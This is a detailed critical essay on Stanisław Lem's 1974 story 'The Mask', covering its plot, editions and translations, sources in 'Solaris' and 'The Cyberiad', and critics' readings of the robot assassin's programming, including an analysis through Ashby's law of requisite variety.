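# Stanisław Lem's "The Mask": a programmed assassin that discovers and resists its purpose

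## The story, its author and how it was written

"The Mask" (Polish "Maska") is a science fiction story of about fifty pages that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published in 1974. Its narrator is a machine that a king's craftsmen have built to seduce and then kill Arrhodes, a thinker who has defied the king. She starts out believing that she is a lady of the court, then discovers her purpose and tries to resist it. She never learns whether she would have succeeded, because Arrhodes dies of earlier wounds before she does anything to him.

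Lem (1921–2006) studied medicine before he turned to writing. By the political thaw of 1956 he had published two novels and a collection of stories. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, finds technical weaknesses in these early books, though the two novels sold very well and Polish schools made them required reading. Lem became known abroad for later works, the novel "Solaris" (1961) and "The Cyberiad" (1965), a cycle of comic fables about robots who build other machines. He also wrote at length about science, and Barnouw (1979), in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, introduces him as a theoretician of science as well as a novelist. "The Mask" draws on both interests, placing fairy-tale elements such as a king, a ball and a monastery around a technical problem.

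### What happens

The story opens in darkness, where jointed metal arms pass along a half-finished thing amid sparks. It is already conscious. It crawls into a round, unlit opening, and the next thing it remembers is crossing the threshold of a ballroom as a beautiful young woman. She acquires language and gender in that moment. She has memories of several girlhoods, which cannot all be hers. She meets Arrhodes over a fallen fan, and they fall in love at once. Before her carriage leaves, she tells him to forget that they met.

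She tries to work out who she is. Her footprints in the snow are too deep, and a bough snaps in her hand. When she revolts against her fate, a needle pricks her thigh and her urge to resist fades. In the royal gardens she tries to tell Arrhodes that she does not love him, but cannot say it. On the third evening she undresses before a mirror and cuts herself open with a lancet. She finds a silver machine like a huge insect inside, and understands that it is herself. Arrhodes comes in, sees her and flees.

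She hunts him by scent, moving fast but pausing to rest. The trail leads to a monastery where he had hidden until two men took him away the night before. A monk hears her confession and asks what she will do when she finds him. She does not know. She wishes him no harm, but her programming may be stronger than her wish. He calls her his sister. At her request, a monk dusts the poles inside her body with iron filings to weaken her sting.

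She follows the captors to a castle in the mountains and finds Arrhodes dying after a fight. She stands over him and neither touches him nor draws back, because she is not sure of herself while he lives. After he dies, she takes the body in her metal limbs, and the story ends with sunrise on the third day.

### What the story leaves vague

The story doesn't establish what Arrhodes did, and critics fill the gap differently. Wróblewski (2007), in *Czy maszyna może być człowiekiem?* ("Can a machine be human?"), counts three versions: he could revive people whom the torturers had killed, with a "water of life"; he led the common people against the king; or he was an ordinary convict on the run. It is also unclear who the two men are who take him from the monastery. Wróblewski considers them his enemies. The Russian critic Buck (1992), in *Maska*, identifies them as his former pupils and says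 he leaves with them willingly, for want of a better choice. Readers therefore cannot be certain whether the narrator's last chase is a rescue from kidnappers or an attack on Arrhodes's friends.

The narrator has no name. Some critics call her Miss Tlenix, but Countess Tlenix is only one of the identities she finds in her memory at the ball, alongside a Duenna Zoroennay and an orphan called Virginia. Descriptions of her metal form vary too. Buck describes a scorpion, while Friedrich (2022), in *Wielość masek w Masce Stanisława Lema* ("The variety of masks in Lem's 'The Mask'"), points out that her own word for it is a mantis. The female mantis is famous for killing the male as they mate, so the word hints at the plot.

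She tells all of this afterwards. Buck points out the small markers of time, such as "still" in the sense of "still at that point", that she uses to separate what she knew during the events from what she knows as she recounts them. When she reports that she was ignorant at the ball, she is therefore remembering her ignorance after learning a good deal about how she works. Her testimony is also all there is, since no other character describes her from the inside and no engineer appears to explain her.

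### Editions and dates

The story first appeared in the magazine *Kultura* in 1974. Two Polish periodicals then had that name, a state-censored weekly in Warsaw and an émigré monthly in Paris that the Polish authorities banned. Lem lived in Kraków and published under his own name with state publishing houses, so the magazine was almost certainly the Warsaw weekly. In 1976 the Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie made the story the title piece of a collection (pp. 5–49). Wróblewski dates that volume to 1977 but gives the same page numbers, so he probably used a later printing or made a mistake. Michael Kandel's English translation followed in 1977 in *Mortal Engines*, a selection of Lem's robot stories (pp. 181–239).

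The story appeared in Russian before it appeared in English. The Soviet popular science monthly *Khimiya i Zhizn* ("Chemistry and Life") published it in 1976 with a preface Lem addressed to the magazine's readers. A Moscow science fiction anthology published it again in 1977, in a translation by I. Levshin, with Lem's preface titled "A Few Words about the Story". Some critics therefore date the preface to 1976 and others to 1977. The passages they quote from the two printings raise the same question in similar words.

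A Polish verb in the past tense shows the gender of its subject, even when the subject is "I". In the assembly scene of the original, which Friedrich quotes at length, the narrator uses neuter endings for herself. Polish speakers hardly ever use these forms, because people normally refer to themselves in the masculine or feminine. The endings become feminine in the same sentence in which she feels her sex arrive. English verbs have no such endings, so Kandel could not show the switch in the verb.

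The loss has misled at least one careful critic. In *(U/od)płciowienie maszyny* (roughly "The (un)gendering of the machine"), the American scholar Parker (1992) worked from the English text and concluded that Lem takes the narrator's womanhood away again once the metal body appears, so that "she" becomes "it". Jarzębski, who translated the essay into Polish, corrected her in his notes, pointing out that the Polish word for machine is feminine and that the narrator, once she has become "she", stays "she" to the end. The mirror scene supports his reading. When the narrator looks at the silver thing inside her, she denies that it is an "it", something foreign, and uses feminine endings as she recognises it as still herself.

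### Where the idea came from

Lem first planned to put "The Mask" inside another tale, "Edukacja Cyfrania" ("The Education of Cyfranio"), which belongs to the Polish edition of "The Cyberiad". He describes the plan in his letters, which Jarzębski edited in 2002 as "Listy albo opór materii" ("Letters, or the resistance of matter"), on pages 83 and 84. This origin accounts for some of the story's oddities. The robot fables take place in kingdoms where feudal manners and advanced machinery exist side by side, and Lem tells them in a mock-antique Polish. "The Mask" has the same kind of kingdom and old-fashioned language, but without the jokes.

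The other source was "Solaris". In that novel, an ocean covering a distant planet sends the scientists studying it living copies of people from their memories. One of them is Harey (Rheya in the older English translation), who looks and behaves like the dead wife of the hero, Kelvin, and only gradually finds out that she is not that woman. Lem explained the connection in an interview with the Yugoslav writer Zoran Živković, which Parker quotes at length. He had kept thinking about a being whom someone or something constructs, much as one builds a house, but who still becomes a person. This had occupied him for so long that he went back to it in "The Mask", and he called it the classical problem of "the freedom and non-freedom of the programmed mind".

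Lem also said that he had changed the point of view. Kelvin narrates "Solaris", so the reader sees its artificial woman only from outside, while the one in "The Mask" tells her own story. Lem could not explain why the subject had drawn him twice, or why he had picked a woman both times when most of the beings in his books are men or have no sex.

The interview probably took place around 1975, since Lem says in it that he wrote "The Mask" "last year" and the story was out in 1974. Parker dates it to 1979, but that is when the journal *Pacific Moana Quarterly* printed it. A date of 1975 would make the interview the earlier of Lem's two main statements about the story, before the preface.

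### Program, automaton, cybernetics

Lem's preface relies on three technical words, none of which the narrator would know.

An automaton, in the older sense, is a figure that moves by itself, like a clockwork doll. Mathematicians use the word for something more abstract. A finite automaton is a machine that can be in only a fixed number of internal states and that passes from one to another by fixed rules. Write s for its present state and x for whatever reaches it from outside. Its next state is then

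s′ = f(s, x)

where f is simply the table of rules. A turnstile is about the smallest useful example. It has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a push locks it again behind the person who goes through, and a push without a coin does nothing. Four lines of table describe everything that it will ever do. A machine with billions of states can behave in far more surprising ways, but the form of the description is the same.

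A program is a set of instructions that fixes what a machine does. The narrator's program is whatever the king's builders put into her for that purpose, and most of it is hidden from her. Clockwork runs through one sequence of movements whatever happens around it, but a program can contain conditions, such as following the target if he runs, or circling if the scent fades until it comes back. A programmed machine can therefore respond sensibly to events that nobody foresaw in detail and still do exactly what its builders intended. So when the narrator reacts to something new, hesitates or changes course, neither she nor the story's critics can conclude from that alone that she has escaped her program.

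Cybernetics, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, is the science of control in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. A dog following a trail does something similar with a scent. The cyberneticists held that one theory could cover both, whatever they were made of, and that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require anything that living things have and machines lack. Anyone who accepts this has to ask whether a person's goals differ in kind from a machine's, or only in who or what set them.

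### Lem's three aims

The first aim Lem gives in the preface is to pose the old problem of free will through an artificial being built to carry out certain tasks. He asks whether it could come to see its purpose as forced on it, and whether it could rebel. He adds that a scientist would call this the problem of how a finite automaton can describe itself.

The plot takes up the two halves of Lem's question roughly in turn. Up to the mirror scene, the narrator is mostly trying to find out what she is. From the monastery onwards, she knows what the king wants of her, and the question is whether she can do anything else. Discovering her purpose does not guarantee that she can resist it, just as a man may know he is an addict and go on drinking. The reverse may also hold, since a machine that never understood it had a task could still drift away from it through some fault.

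Buck compares this question with one that troubled Dostoevsky, whose "underground man" imagines a person who comes from a chemist's retort rather than from nature. Buck argues that Dostoevsky's problem is a moral one, about what a good deed is worth if something outside the person produced it. Lem's question is at first about knowledge. His narrator wants to know which of her urges are her own, and guilt and duty play little part until later. The contrast is useful but fits the first half of the story better than the second, because by the time she kneels to a monk in her mantis form, she is also asking about right and wrong.

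Lem's second aim was to try out this science fiction problem in a setting where no one would expect it, so he wrote a love story in the manner of a Gothic novel. He then looked for cybernetic explanations of the genre's stock ingredients, including fatal love, jealousy and love at first sight. He explained the last as imprinting, as when a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. Lem says the narrator's attachment is of the same kind but comes from a program that others wrote.

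The ball scene supports him, with one qualification. As the narrator studies Arrhodes's features, she feels as if she had been carrying an undeveloped photographic negative of him, which his face was now filling in. A gosling has no such negative and can attach itself to a goose, a scientist or a cardboard box, depending on what it sees. The narrator's builders chose Arrhodes in advance, and meeting him only triggers what they had prepared. Her love therefore depends less on chance than a gosling's attachment does, and much less than most people's love.

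The third aim was to borrow from fantasy the motif of a heroine's horrible transformation and give it a rational cause. A program replaces the fairy-tale spell that turns a princess into a beast, and the beast has been inside this heroine since she was built. Throughout the story, the narrator speaks of destiny and of what is written in her where an engineer would speak of instructions. Buck concludes that the program plays the part that fate plays in older literature.

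Lem probably played up the science in the preface, which he wrote for the readers of a chemistry magazine some two years after the story. He even remarks there that the heroine's beliefs about herself are illusions, though Buck suspects that Lem was partly joking at his own expense. But the preface agrees on the main point with the earlier interview, which Lem gave to a fellow writer and not for an audience of chemists. He thought he was writing about whether a programmed mind can be free, and he doesn't answer that question in either text.

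Buck places "The Mask" between the Romantic tales of artificial beings, such as Mary Shelley's "Frankenstein" and E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", and the robot revolts of the twentieth century, such as Karel Čapek's play "R.U.R.", which introduced the word "robot". Friedrich sees an important kinship with Hoffmann's Olimpia, a mechanical doll. A student falls in love with her, and her exposure helps drive him mad. Hoffmann tells the story from the student's side, and Olimpia says almost nothing but "Ah, ah!"

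## How the king's assassin is built to work

The king's machine has to win over Arrhodes before killing him, whereas Hoffmann's Olimpia only has to dance, sigh and keep still. In *My Mother Was a Computer*, the American critic Hayles (2005) traces the order of the machine's tasks to a promise. The king swore to his dying mother that if harm came to Arrhodes, it would be of Arrhodes's own choosing (p. 193; page numbers here and below refer to Kandel's translation).

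### The vow

The king hates Arrhodes more than anyone, but the promise rules out ordinary methods such as sending soldiers or a poisoner, because that would be the king's choice. He needs a danger that Arrhodes will approach of his own accord, such as a beautiful stranger at a ball. In *Máscara* (1996), Joanna Orzechowska's Spanish translation, any harm will come by the wise man's own hand. This is stricter than Kandel's "choosing", but both wordings require Arrhodes to act first.

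Arrhodes chooses her several times. He follows the narrator across the ballroom, asks where and when they can meet, comes to the gardens, and on the third evening walks into her room after she has told him to leave her alone. Hayles concludes that his choosing her starts the hunting program. No passage shows this directly, so it is an inference, but the timing supports it, because he walks in just as she has uncovered the metal hunter inside her. Still, Arrhodes thought he was choosing a lady, and agreeing to a love affair doesn't mean agreeing to whatever his lover turns out to contain, so the king has kept little more than the letter of his promise.

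The narrator can't tell whether someone mentioned the vow during the ball or she worked it out herself, so it is one of the less certain parts of the reconstruction. But the plot makes much more sense with the vow, because a king who only wanted a man dead would not need to hold a ball.

The king doesn't need to supervise her either, because whatever controls her runs without an operator. At the ball she believes that he could send her back where she came from with a twitch of his signet ring. Yet he doesn't look at the couple when he passes them on his way out, and she compares herself to a hired killer whose employer doesn't need to check on the work. Parker quotes a later passage in which she realises that even the king's death would not release her.

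### The lure

The builders prepared her to recognise Arrhodes, as the image of the photographic negative suggests. They also had to make sure that he would notice her, and some of the equipment for this works without her consent. When he picks up her fan, she blushes and feels the heat in her ear lobes, but she isn't embarrassed or excited (p. 190). She attributes the blush to the same source as the knowledge that entered her on the threshold, and classes it with her fan, her crinoline and her hairdo as something the court expects. The blush annoys her, and she tries to suppress it by willpower.

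Her intelligence is also part of the lure. During the ball it occurs to her that she could save Arrhodes by boring him, and she tries to say something stupid, but everything she says comes out sharp and amusing. Buck explains why this would suit the king's purpose. Arrhodes is lonely and worn out by his own cleverness and by other people's lack of it, so the face most likely to hold his attention is one that shows hard thinking. The narrator is thinking hard because she has no idea who she is. Her confusion therefore makes her a better lure, and her builders had no reason to remove it.

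The machinery is not perfect. When the assassin enters the ballroom, she stops in front of the king, and she later feels certain that her makers had not intended this. The mistake has no consequences at the time, but in the carriage afterwards it gives her some hope, because she reasons that a destiny subject to errors may not be a real destiny.

### The ready-made pasts

Within minutes, Arrhodes asks her who she is. Her builders expected the question and gave her several sets of memories. One has a granite tower, a drawbridge, cries in the night and blood in a copper dish. Another has whitewashed walls, withered palms, sticky dates and stone stairs going down to a bay. She senses that each could take on substance if she acknowledged it, and that the ones she didn't mention would vanish (p. 192).

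None of these lives happened, so "true" here can only mean something like "settled". Whichever past she affirmed would become the one she remembered and spoke from. Hayles compares her to a programmable memory chip, which leaves the factory blank and can be written only once, permanently. The builders could not know in advance which kind of lady would appeal to Arrhodes most, and this design let them leave the decision until she was talking to him.

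The assassin declines to choose among her memories because she doesn't want to begin with a lie and suspects a trap in each of them. Instead she tries out a past of her own, in which she is a madwoman who has slipped away from worried relatives. She rather likes this idea, since people can recover from madness. Hayles says this past can't take hold because it isn't among the inputs the builders allowed for.

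The chip comparison fits the offer of several pasts better than it fits what follows. The narrator never picks a past, and the seduction works anyway, so the mission can't have depended on her picking one. The physician finds the unused histories still inside her when he examines her at the monastery, so they don't disappear either. The number three is also a simplification. Hayles lists Mignonne from the north, Angelita from the south and Tlenix, and only Tlenix matches the identities already mentioned from the ball. Some of these may be different names for the same past, but the story never makes this clear.

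### The speech lock and the needle

As they part after the ball, Arrhodes asks where and when he can see her again. She answers that never and nowhere would be better. She adds that she isn't toying with him and that he should look within himself to see how good the advice is. She can think anything she likes, but when she tries to say more, she feels "a muteness, like a key turned in a lock" (p. 195).

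The lock therefore restricts her speech but not her thoughts. It also seems to be selective. She can warn Arrhodes with "Never and nowhere" and tell him she wishes he would forget her, but she cannot say the one sentence he could not misunderstand. A woman in love might say either of the first two things in order to be contradicted, and Arrhodes takes them that way. One explanation is that the lock blocks words according to their likely effect on him. A simpler one is that it blocks only plain statements about the plot, and the conventions of courtship lead him to misread her warnings. The scene fits both explanations. She has no rule to go by, and compares speaking to crossing a bog in the dark, feeling with one foot for ground that will hold. Moments after her warning, she tells him when the royal gardens open and promises to leave a note in a hollow oak beside the swan pond.

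Her carriage is another piece of equipment. It has no windows and no door handle on the inside, and she hears neither hooves nor wheels. The padded ceiling is so low that she feels shut up in a tilting container. Alone there, she begins to refuse her fate, repeating "no" six times in the Polish text. Something like a metal snake's head then buds out in front of her and pricks the outside of her thigh, above the knee, and she feels a faint pain and then nothing.

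Hayles takes this to mean that the injection switches off the assassin's consciousness, and the break in the narration supports that reading. The Polish text also calls it a prick that paralyses revolt. But it does not erase her memory of the revolt. In the gardens the next day she remembers the needle well enough to want Arrhodes as an ally against whoever used it, though she can't tell him that her love comes from the same source (p. 209). This is a serious weakness in a device meant to keep her obedient, because it stops one outburst but leaves her with evidence that someone is controlling her.

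The needle apparently belongs to the carriage rather than her body, so it can only reach her while she is inside. No such device controls her on the hunt, where the program and the thought of what would happen if she gave up keep her to her task. She expects the king would send mechanical dogs after her, as merciless as she is, and that no human company would take her in even if she escaped the dogs.

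### The mirror

When she cuts herself open on the third evening, from the breastbone to the groin, the flesh is pink and doesn't bleed. Inside lies a folded silver shape with a long abdomen, like a small coffin, so clean that it reflects the candle flames. Its legs are as thin as pincers and run on into the flesh around them (pp. 213–215). This connection suggests that the woman was more than a costume over the machine, and the metal limbs may well have moved her from within.

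Once Arrhodes has fled, the woman's body sinks to its knees and topples on its side, and she crawls out of it and leaves it on the floor. She doesn't have to learn to use her new limbs, because their movements are already written into the metal (p. 215). Critics disagree over whether she cut herself open in revolt or because she was programmed to. The scene is effective as part of an execution. Buck finds the punishment refined because Arrhodes's pursuer is the woman he loved. Arrhodes can suffer from this only if he has watched the machine come out of the woman.

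The narrator keeps her mind after the human mask comes off. Well into the chase, she insists that she is not a lifeless mechanism with a pair of hunting lungs but a being that has a mind and uses it (p. 221). The critic Mark Rose, whom Parker quotes, overstated the change when he wrote in 1981 that language and consciousness disappear with the mask, leaving a subhuman instrument of pursuit. Hayles more accurately observes that the narrator's thoughts race along with no connection to what her body is doing in the ballroom, and that the two run more closely together after the mirror scene.

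Friedrich's comparison to a mantis has better support than Buck's to a scorpion, because the narrator makes it herself. A scorpion would account for the sting, which a mantis lacks, but a scorpion's sting is at the tip of its tail, and the narrator's comes out of a shaft in her belly. In the mirror scene she also compares the folded shape to a pupa, a stage that neither mantises nor scorpions go through. So the builders copied no single animal for her insect-like metal form.

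### The wait and the chase

She waits three days before going after Arrhodes, and wonders why. She first thinks the program is giving him time to understand the full horror of his position. Then she thinks the head start makes the hunt a better test of her skill, in which she now takes some pride. Buck gives the first explanation for the rests she takes later, during the pursuit. Both ideas are guesses, but the first explains more. A machine whose only task was to kill Arrhodes could have done it in the bedroom, when he was a few steps away. The builders evidently wanted him to be afraid for some time before he died.

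She follows his scent for months, and during the chase she forgets what he looks like. On the night runs her awareness narrows until she no longer knows whom she is tracking, or whether she is tracking anyone. She knows only that she must keep moving so that one particular trail of particles in the air persists and grows stronger (p. 218). This is almost a pure feedback loop. It doesn't depend on her knowing his face, his name or the reason for the hunt, so it keeps working while the rest of her sleeps.

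It does have one weakness, which is that scent can run out. When it does, she has to ask the monks for help.

### What the physician finds

The monastery's physician, who used to work on robots, is the only character in the story who inspects the assassin's insides with any expertise. She lies on her back while he examines her. Hayles points out that she is harmless in that position, because her sting can come forward out of its shaft only when she stands upright.

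He first reports that he can't remove the sting without killing her. Something she needs to live runs through it, so the builders didn't just add it at the end.

The physician also finds a part he has never seen before, a store of women's histories, full of names and phrases that entice the mind. A conductor runs from it down into what he calls the "fatal core" (p. 229). He says that none of her predecessors had this part, so the king has evidently used hunting machines before. He considers the histories superfluous in such a machine and thinks she may be the most advanced one yet.

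He doesn't say what the conductor is for. Hayles takes it as a sign that the narrator's womanhood is essential to her even after the seduction is over. The vow suggests a more practical explanation. The machine could not lawfully begin hunting Arrhodes until he had chosen her, so the builders needed to connect the part that courts him to the part that kills him, and the conductor may do this. That would also explain why her predecessors had no conductor, if the king had made no promises about their victims.

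The physician dusts her core with iron filings, which may slightly widen her freedom. Filings cling to the poles of a magnet and divert part of its field, weakening its pull on anything further away, so if the core works by magnetism, the dust might loosen its hold a little. Hayles regards the treatment as one of Lem's jokes, a homely remedy for a very advanced machine, and nobody in the story tests whether it has worked. Parker describes the dusting as the narrator's request, but in Hayles's account the physician offers it, and the narrator accepts because she notices that both monks are looking at her, which suggests that she may only want their trust. The same doubt applies to her conversation with the older monk, who calls her his sister and is judging her partly by what she tells him.

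### Why a hunting machine needs a mind

The assassin needed a mind at the ball, because Arrhodes would not have fallen in love with a fool. The reason for leaving that mind running in a metal insect that tracks by smell is less clear, but one of the monks suggests an explanation. Human fugitives know how to disguise themselves and can outwit a machine that only calculates, so the builders gave the hunter an intelligence that can question its quarry. The foremost experts on the human psyche devised the questions (p. 229). On this view, much of the chase involves working out what a particular man would do next.

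The monastery episode illustrates his point, because it requires reasoning that a scent-following loop could not do. She has lost the trail, and the only people who can help her have strong reasons to lie. She realizes that they could send her the wrong way, and this is part of why she agrees to the examination.

Hayles doesn't think the monk's reason is enough. It explains why the narrator's mind would wake when she has a question to ask, but not why she keeps thinking about herself along the way and objects to being taken for a pair of lungs. Hayles is right that the narrator thinks much more than the job requires. The night runs give the monk some support, though, because the narrator's mind fades during them when it has nothing to solve, as we would expect if the builders wanted it only for the difficult parts.

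Her makers may have been unable to avoid the surplus. Hayles explains another leftover in a similar way, the narrator's memory of lying on the assembly line, which the narrator thinks her makers should have wiped (p. 202). Evolutionary biologists call this a spandrel, a feature that natural selection never favoured in itself but that came along with one that it did. Perhaps a mind good enough to outguess Arrhodes can't help wondering about itself. In that case the monk is right about why she has a mind, and Hayles is right that it does more than he allows for.

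| Part | What it does | Does the narrator know of it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared recognition of Arrhodes | Picks out the target and starts her attachment to him | Partly. She feels that his face completes something in her, but not what it is for |
| Blush, manners and wit | Attract him and hold his interest | Yes. She notices that the blush isn't hers and that she can't play the fool |
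| Ready-made pasts | Supply an answer when he asks who she is | Yes, and she suspects a trap. She learns of the wire to the core only from the physician |
| Speech lock | Stops any warning that he would understand | Yes, from the moment she tries to give one |
| Needle in the carriage | Ends her revolt | Not until it pricks her. She remembers it the next day |
| Woman's body | Hides the hunter and carries out the seduction | No. She takes it for herself until the third evening |
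| Metal body | Pursues and kills | No, until she cuts herself open |
| Three-day delay | Probably gives Arrhodes time to be afraid | She knows that she is waiting and guesses at the reason |
| Tracking by scent | Finds him at any distance while the trail lasts | Yes, and she is proud of it |
| Sting | Kills him | Yes, on the hunt. The physician tells her that she can't live without it |
| Mind | Wins Arrhodes at the ball, then outguesses him on the run | She knows that she has one. She hears a reason for it only at the monastery |

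## The reading in which the program stays in control

The narrator is the first to suggest that she never escapes. Soon after crawling out of the woman's body, she decides that the cut she made before the mirror "had not been altogether my rebellion" (p. 215). She suspects that it was a foreseen rebellion, which her builders had expected and made part of their plan, so that in rebelling she was submitting completely.

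She takes the suspicion further on her last run, after leaving the monastery. She says she deceived the monks, but also that she didn't, because she really did want to be free. She can't say what she meant to do with her freedom. When she pushed the blade in, she also didn't know whether she wanted to kill herself or only to find out what she was. Later events have convinced her that the builders foresaw that step. If so, she reasons, they may also have planted her hope of freedom to make her run more eagerly. She calls this hope a "perfidious spur" (p. 231).

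In Kandel's English translation, the hope "could have been just an illusion", which leaves open that it was real. The Polish original, which Parker quotes at length, has *mogła być tylko urojeniem* (p. 44), which can mean the same thing but can also mean that the hope could only be a delusion.

A spur of this kind would work because she can't rescue Arrhodes without catching up with him. Whether she means to kill him or to save him from the two men, she has to follow the same trail at the same speed, and the two aims require different actions only once she reaches him. Without hope, she might have given up in the mountains, but the belief that she could still save him would keep her going, still armed with the sting.

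The speech lock and the needle in the carriage also support her suspicion, and this evidence doesn't depend on her opinion. The builders clearly expected some resistance, or they wouldn't have restrained her, but this doesn't prove that they could deal with every kind of resistance.

### How defiance helps the king

Buck turns the narrator's suspicion into a general account of the program. The more Arrhodes loves her, the more terrible his execution will be, which Buck considers the main principle of the program's design. Anything she does that feeds his love or his hope therefore helps the king, whatever she intended. Buck applies this to her warnings, the cut and the slowness of the hunt, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

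The warnings fit this reading best. As her carriage moves off after the ball, the narrator realises that Arrhodes could interpret her parting wish as a sign that she fears her own feelings. In the gardens he takes her tangled speeches as signs of passion or fear of gossip, and falls more deeply in love. Here readers know both what she intended and how he understood it.

Buck thinks she turned to the lancet because she could not warn Arrhodes directly, and that she was looking for any way out, even a suicidal one. Arrhodes then walks in against her orders, and the act that might have ended her service to the king begins the hunt instead. To plan this, the builders would have had to foresee his disobedience as well as hers, or design a machine that could start the hunt whenever he appeared.

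Buck's case is weakest on the hunt. He argues that the narrator's doubts and slackening pace would have given Arrhodes the illusion of safety, making the execution harder to bear. That is a reasonable guess about a fugitive's feelings, but she is nowhere near him at the time and can't report them. Buck also thinks that her rests gave Arrhodes time to be afraid, so on his reading the slow pursuit helps the king both by frightening Arrhodes and by reassuring him. A fast pursuit would presumably have frightened him too, and Buck doesn't describe any pace that would have harmed the plan.

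The two men who take Arrhodes from the monastery are also compatible with this reading. Buck suggests that they might be part of the program, there to raise his hopes before the narrator destroys them. The king might also have sent them at short notice because she had slipped out of control, or he might have planned her disobedience and discarded her once he no longer needed her. Buck offers these only as possibilities, alongside others in which the men act on their own. A hurried operation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, since it requires someone to be watching a machine that runs without an operator.

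Even if the narrator had rescued her target, she might still have been following her program. Near the end, she is thrilled that she can't predict what she will do. She then wonders whether her makers showed their wisdom by letting her find boundless power in both helping and destroying (Polish edition, p. 48). Buck concludes that the program allowed for both outcomes.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

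Buck supports his account with a law from cybernetics that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in "An Introduction to Cybernetics" (1956). Buck quotes it at second hand, in a form that requires a controlling device to be at least as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's own version concerns variety, here the number of different moves each side can make.

Ashby explains it through a game. The blog post *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020) reprints the rules. Two players, D and R, can see a table of letters. D picks a row, then R, knowing D's choice, picks a column. The letter where the two cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. As the companion post *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* shows, R can always win with Ashby's first table because every row contains an *a*.

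Suppose the narrator plays D and the king's program plays R. She has six kinds of defiance, and the program has three countermeasures, α, β and γ. Suppose also that each countermeasure has a different result against each kind of defiance, so no letter appears twice in a column. The letters below are invented to fit that rule.

| What she does | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns Arrhodes | **a** | c | d |
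| Revolts in the carriage | c | **a** | e |
| Turns a blade on herself | d | f | **a** |
| Slows the hunt | **b** | d | c |
| Asks outsiders for help | e | **b** | f |
| Attacks his captors | f | e | **b** |

Let *a* be the death that the king wants. The program can bring it about in the first three rows by choosing the cells in bold. The last three rows contain no *a*, because each column has only one and it is in the first three rows. The best the program can do in the last three rows is get *b* every time, so the only outcomes overall are *a* and *b*.

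No rearrangement of the letters would bring this down to one. A letter can appear at most once in each of the three columns, so it can cover at most three rows, and six rows therefore need at least two letters. In general, the number of outcomes that remain is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and *Ashby Ch 11*, an online guide to the chapter, gives the law in that form:

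V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response)

In the example, she has about 2.58 units of variety, using base-2 logarithms, and the program has about 1.58. The difference is one unit, which corresponds to two possible outcomes. To guarantee *a*, the builders would need at least six countermeasures.

Buck treats the law almost as a guarantee that they had enough. In his account, the program answers each of the narrator's acts of reflection with one of its own, so the law always holds. But the law also holds in the table above, where the king fails to get what he wants in half the rows. It states what a controller needs to succeed, but doesn't establish whether the king's builders supplied it.

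*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and objects to treating it as an empirical truth. *Ashby Ch 11* is much more favourable to the law but also says that no experiment could overthrow it, since it only describes which tables are possible. So Buck would need evidence from the story to show that the program had an answer to everything the assassin tried.

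### What the builders would have needed

A controller needs enough countermeasures, but it must also know which one to use, as Heylighen points out in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, and the choice gets harder as the options increase. A needle that went off during the ball, for instance, would have ruined the seduction. Heylighen considers his law equivalent to Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 principle that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

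On this reading, the king's builders would have needed a model of the narrator's mind good enough to anticipate the kinds of things she would try, even after she guessed that there was a program. They would also have had to finish it before the ball, because nobody is there to correct her afterwards. The story gives some reason to doubt that they managed this. She stops in front of the king when she isn't supposed to, and the needle leaves her with a clear memory of her revolt.

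However, one response can sometimes deal with many disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison. It can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but this is normally enough to get it out of danger, even in quite a complicated environment. The king is in a similar position with the warnings, because Arrhodes hears each of them as encouragement and the program hardly needs to respond. In the game, this would put the same letter in several rows of one column, which the game's example ruled out, and the minimum of two outcomes would no longer hold.

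Some defiance is also easy to predict. At one point the narrator resolves to wait until more faults appear in the plan and to make a blade out of them. She doesn't care whether she turns it on the king, herself or anyone else, as long as this goes against the fate imposed on her (Polish edition, p. 21). An adversary who knows she will do anything forbidden can manage her by forbidding what he wants her to do.

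In a footnote, Parker suggests another way to make the builders' task easier, borrowing from dynamical systems theory the idea of a determinism that doesn't settle every detail. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, though its path depends on where it started and how it was pushed. In the same way, the king may have fixed Arrhodes's death and left the route to local chance, including the narrator's own decisions. The narrator's apparent escape from the program may then be a local revolt within limits the program allows. The outcomes *a* and *b* in the table could both be deaths, one in a bedroom and one in a castle, and either would satisfy the king.

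This is the most plausible version of the reading, because it doesn't require the builders to have foreseen the lancet, the monks or the kidnapping. It leaves the narrator free in everything except the one matter she cares about. But it is hard to reconcile with Buck's account. If the king only wants Arrhodes dead, he doesn't need her hesitation to make the execution crueller, and if he wants a particular kind of execution, he can't leave so much to chance.

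### Lem's remark and Rose's hunter

Lem seems to support this reading in his preface in *Khimiya i Zhizn* (1976, no. 7), where he says that the heroine's illusions and false judgements are unavoidable when someone builds automata with very far-reaching autonomy. Buck takes him to mean that the program stays fully in force and that her emotions are only noise in the system. The preface is the closest Lem comes to answering his own question about whether such a being could rebel.

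The remark is less decisive than Buck's paraphrase. Lem doesn't specify which of her beliefs are illusions. She is certainly wrong to think that she is a court lady, as every reading of the story accepts. The remark also doesn't support the idea of the spur, because if nobody could have avoided the illusion, the builders didn't plant it to make her run faster. If Lem is right, her sense of freedom could be a by-product of building such a capable machine, and the king need not have planned it.

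Buck also warns against taking Lem at his word. If the remark were the whole meaning of the story, he says, "The Mask" would be a treatise on cybernetics presented as fiction. He compares Lem's remark to the end of Pushkin's comic poem "The Little House in Kolomna", where the poet tells readers they won't squeeze anything more out of it. The critic Vladislav Khodasevich called this cunning, because it makes readers want to squeeze out more than the poet did. Buck suspects that Lem was joking, but he bases this on the comparison and has no direct evidence.

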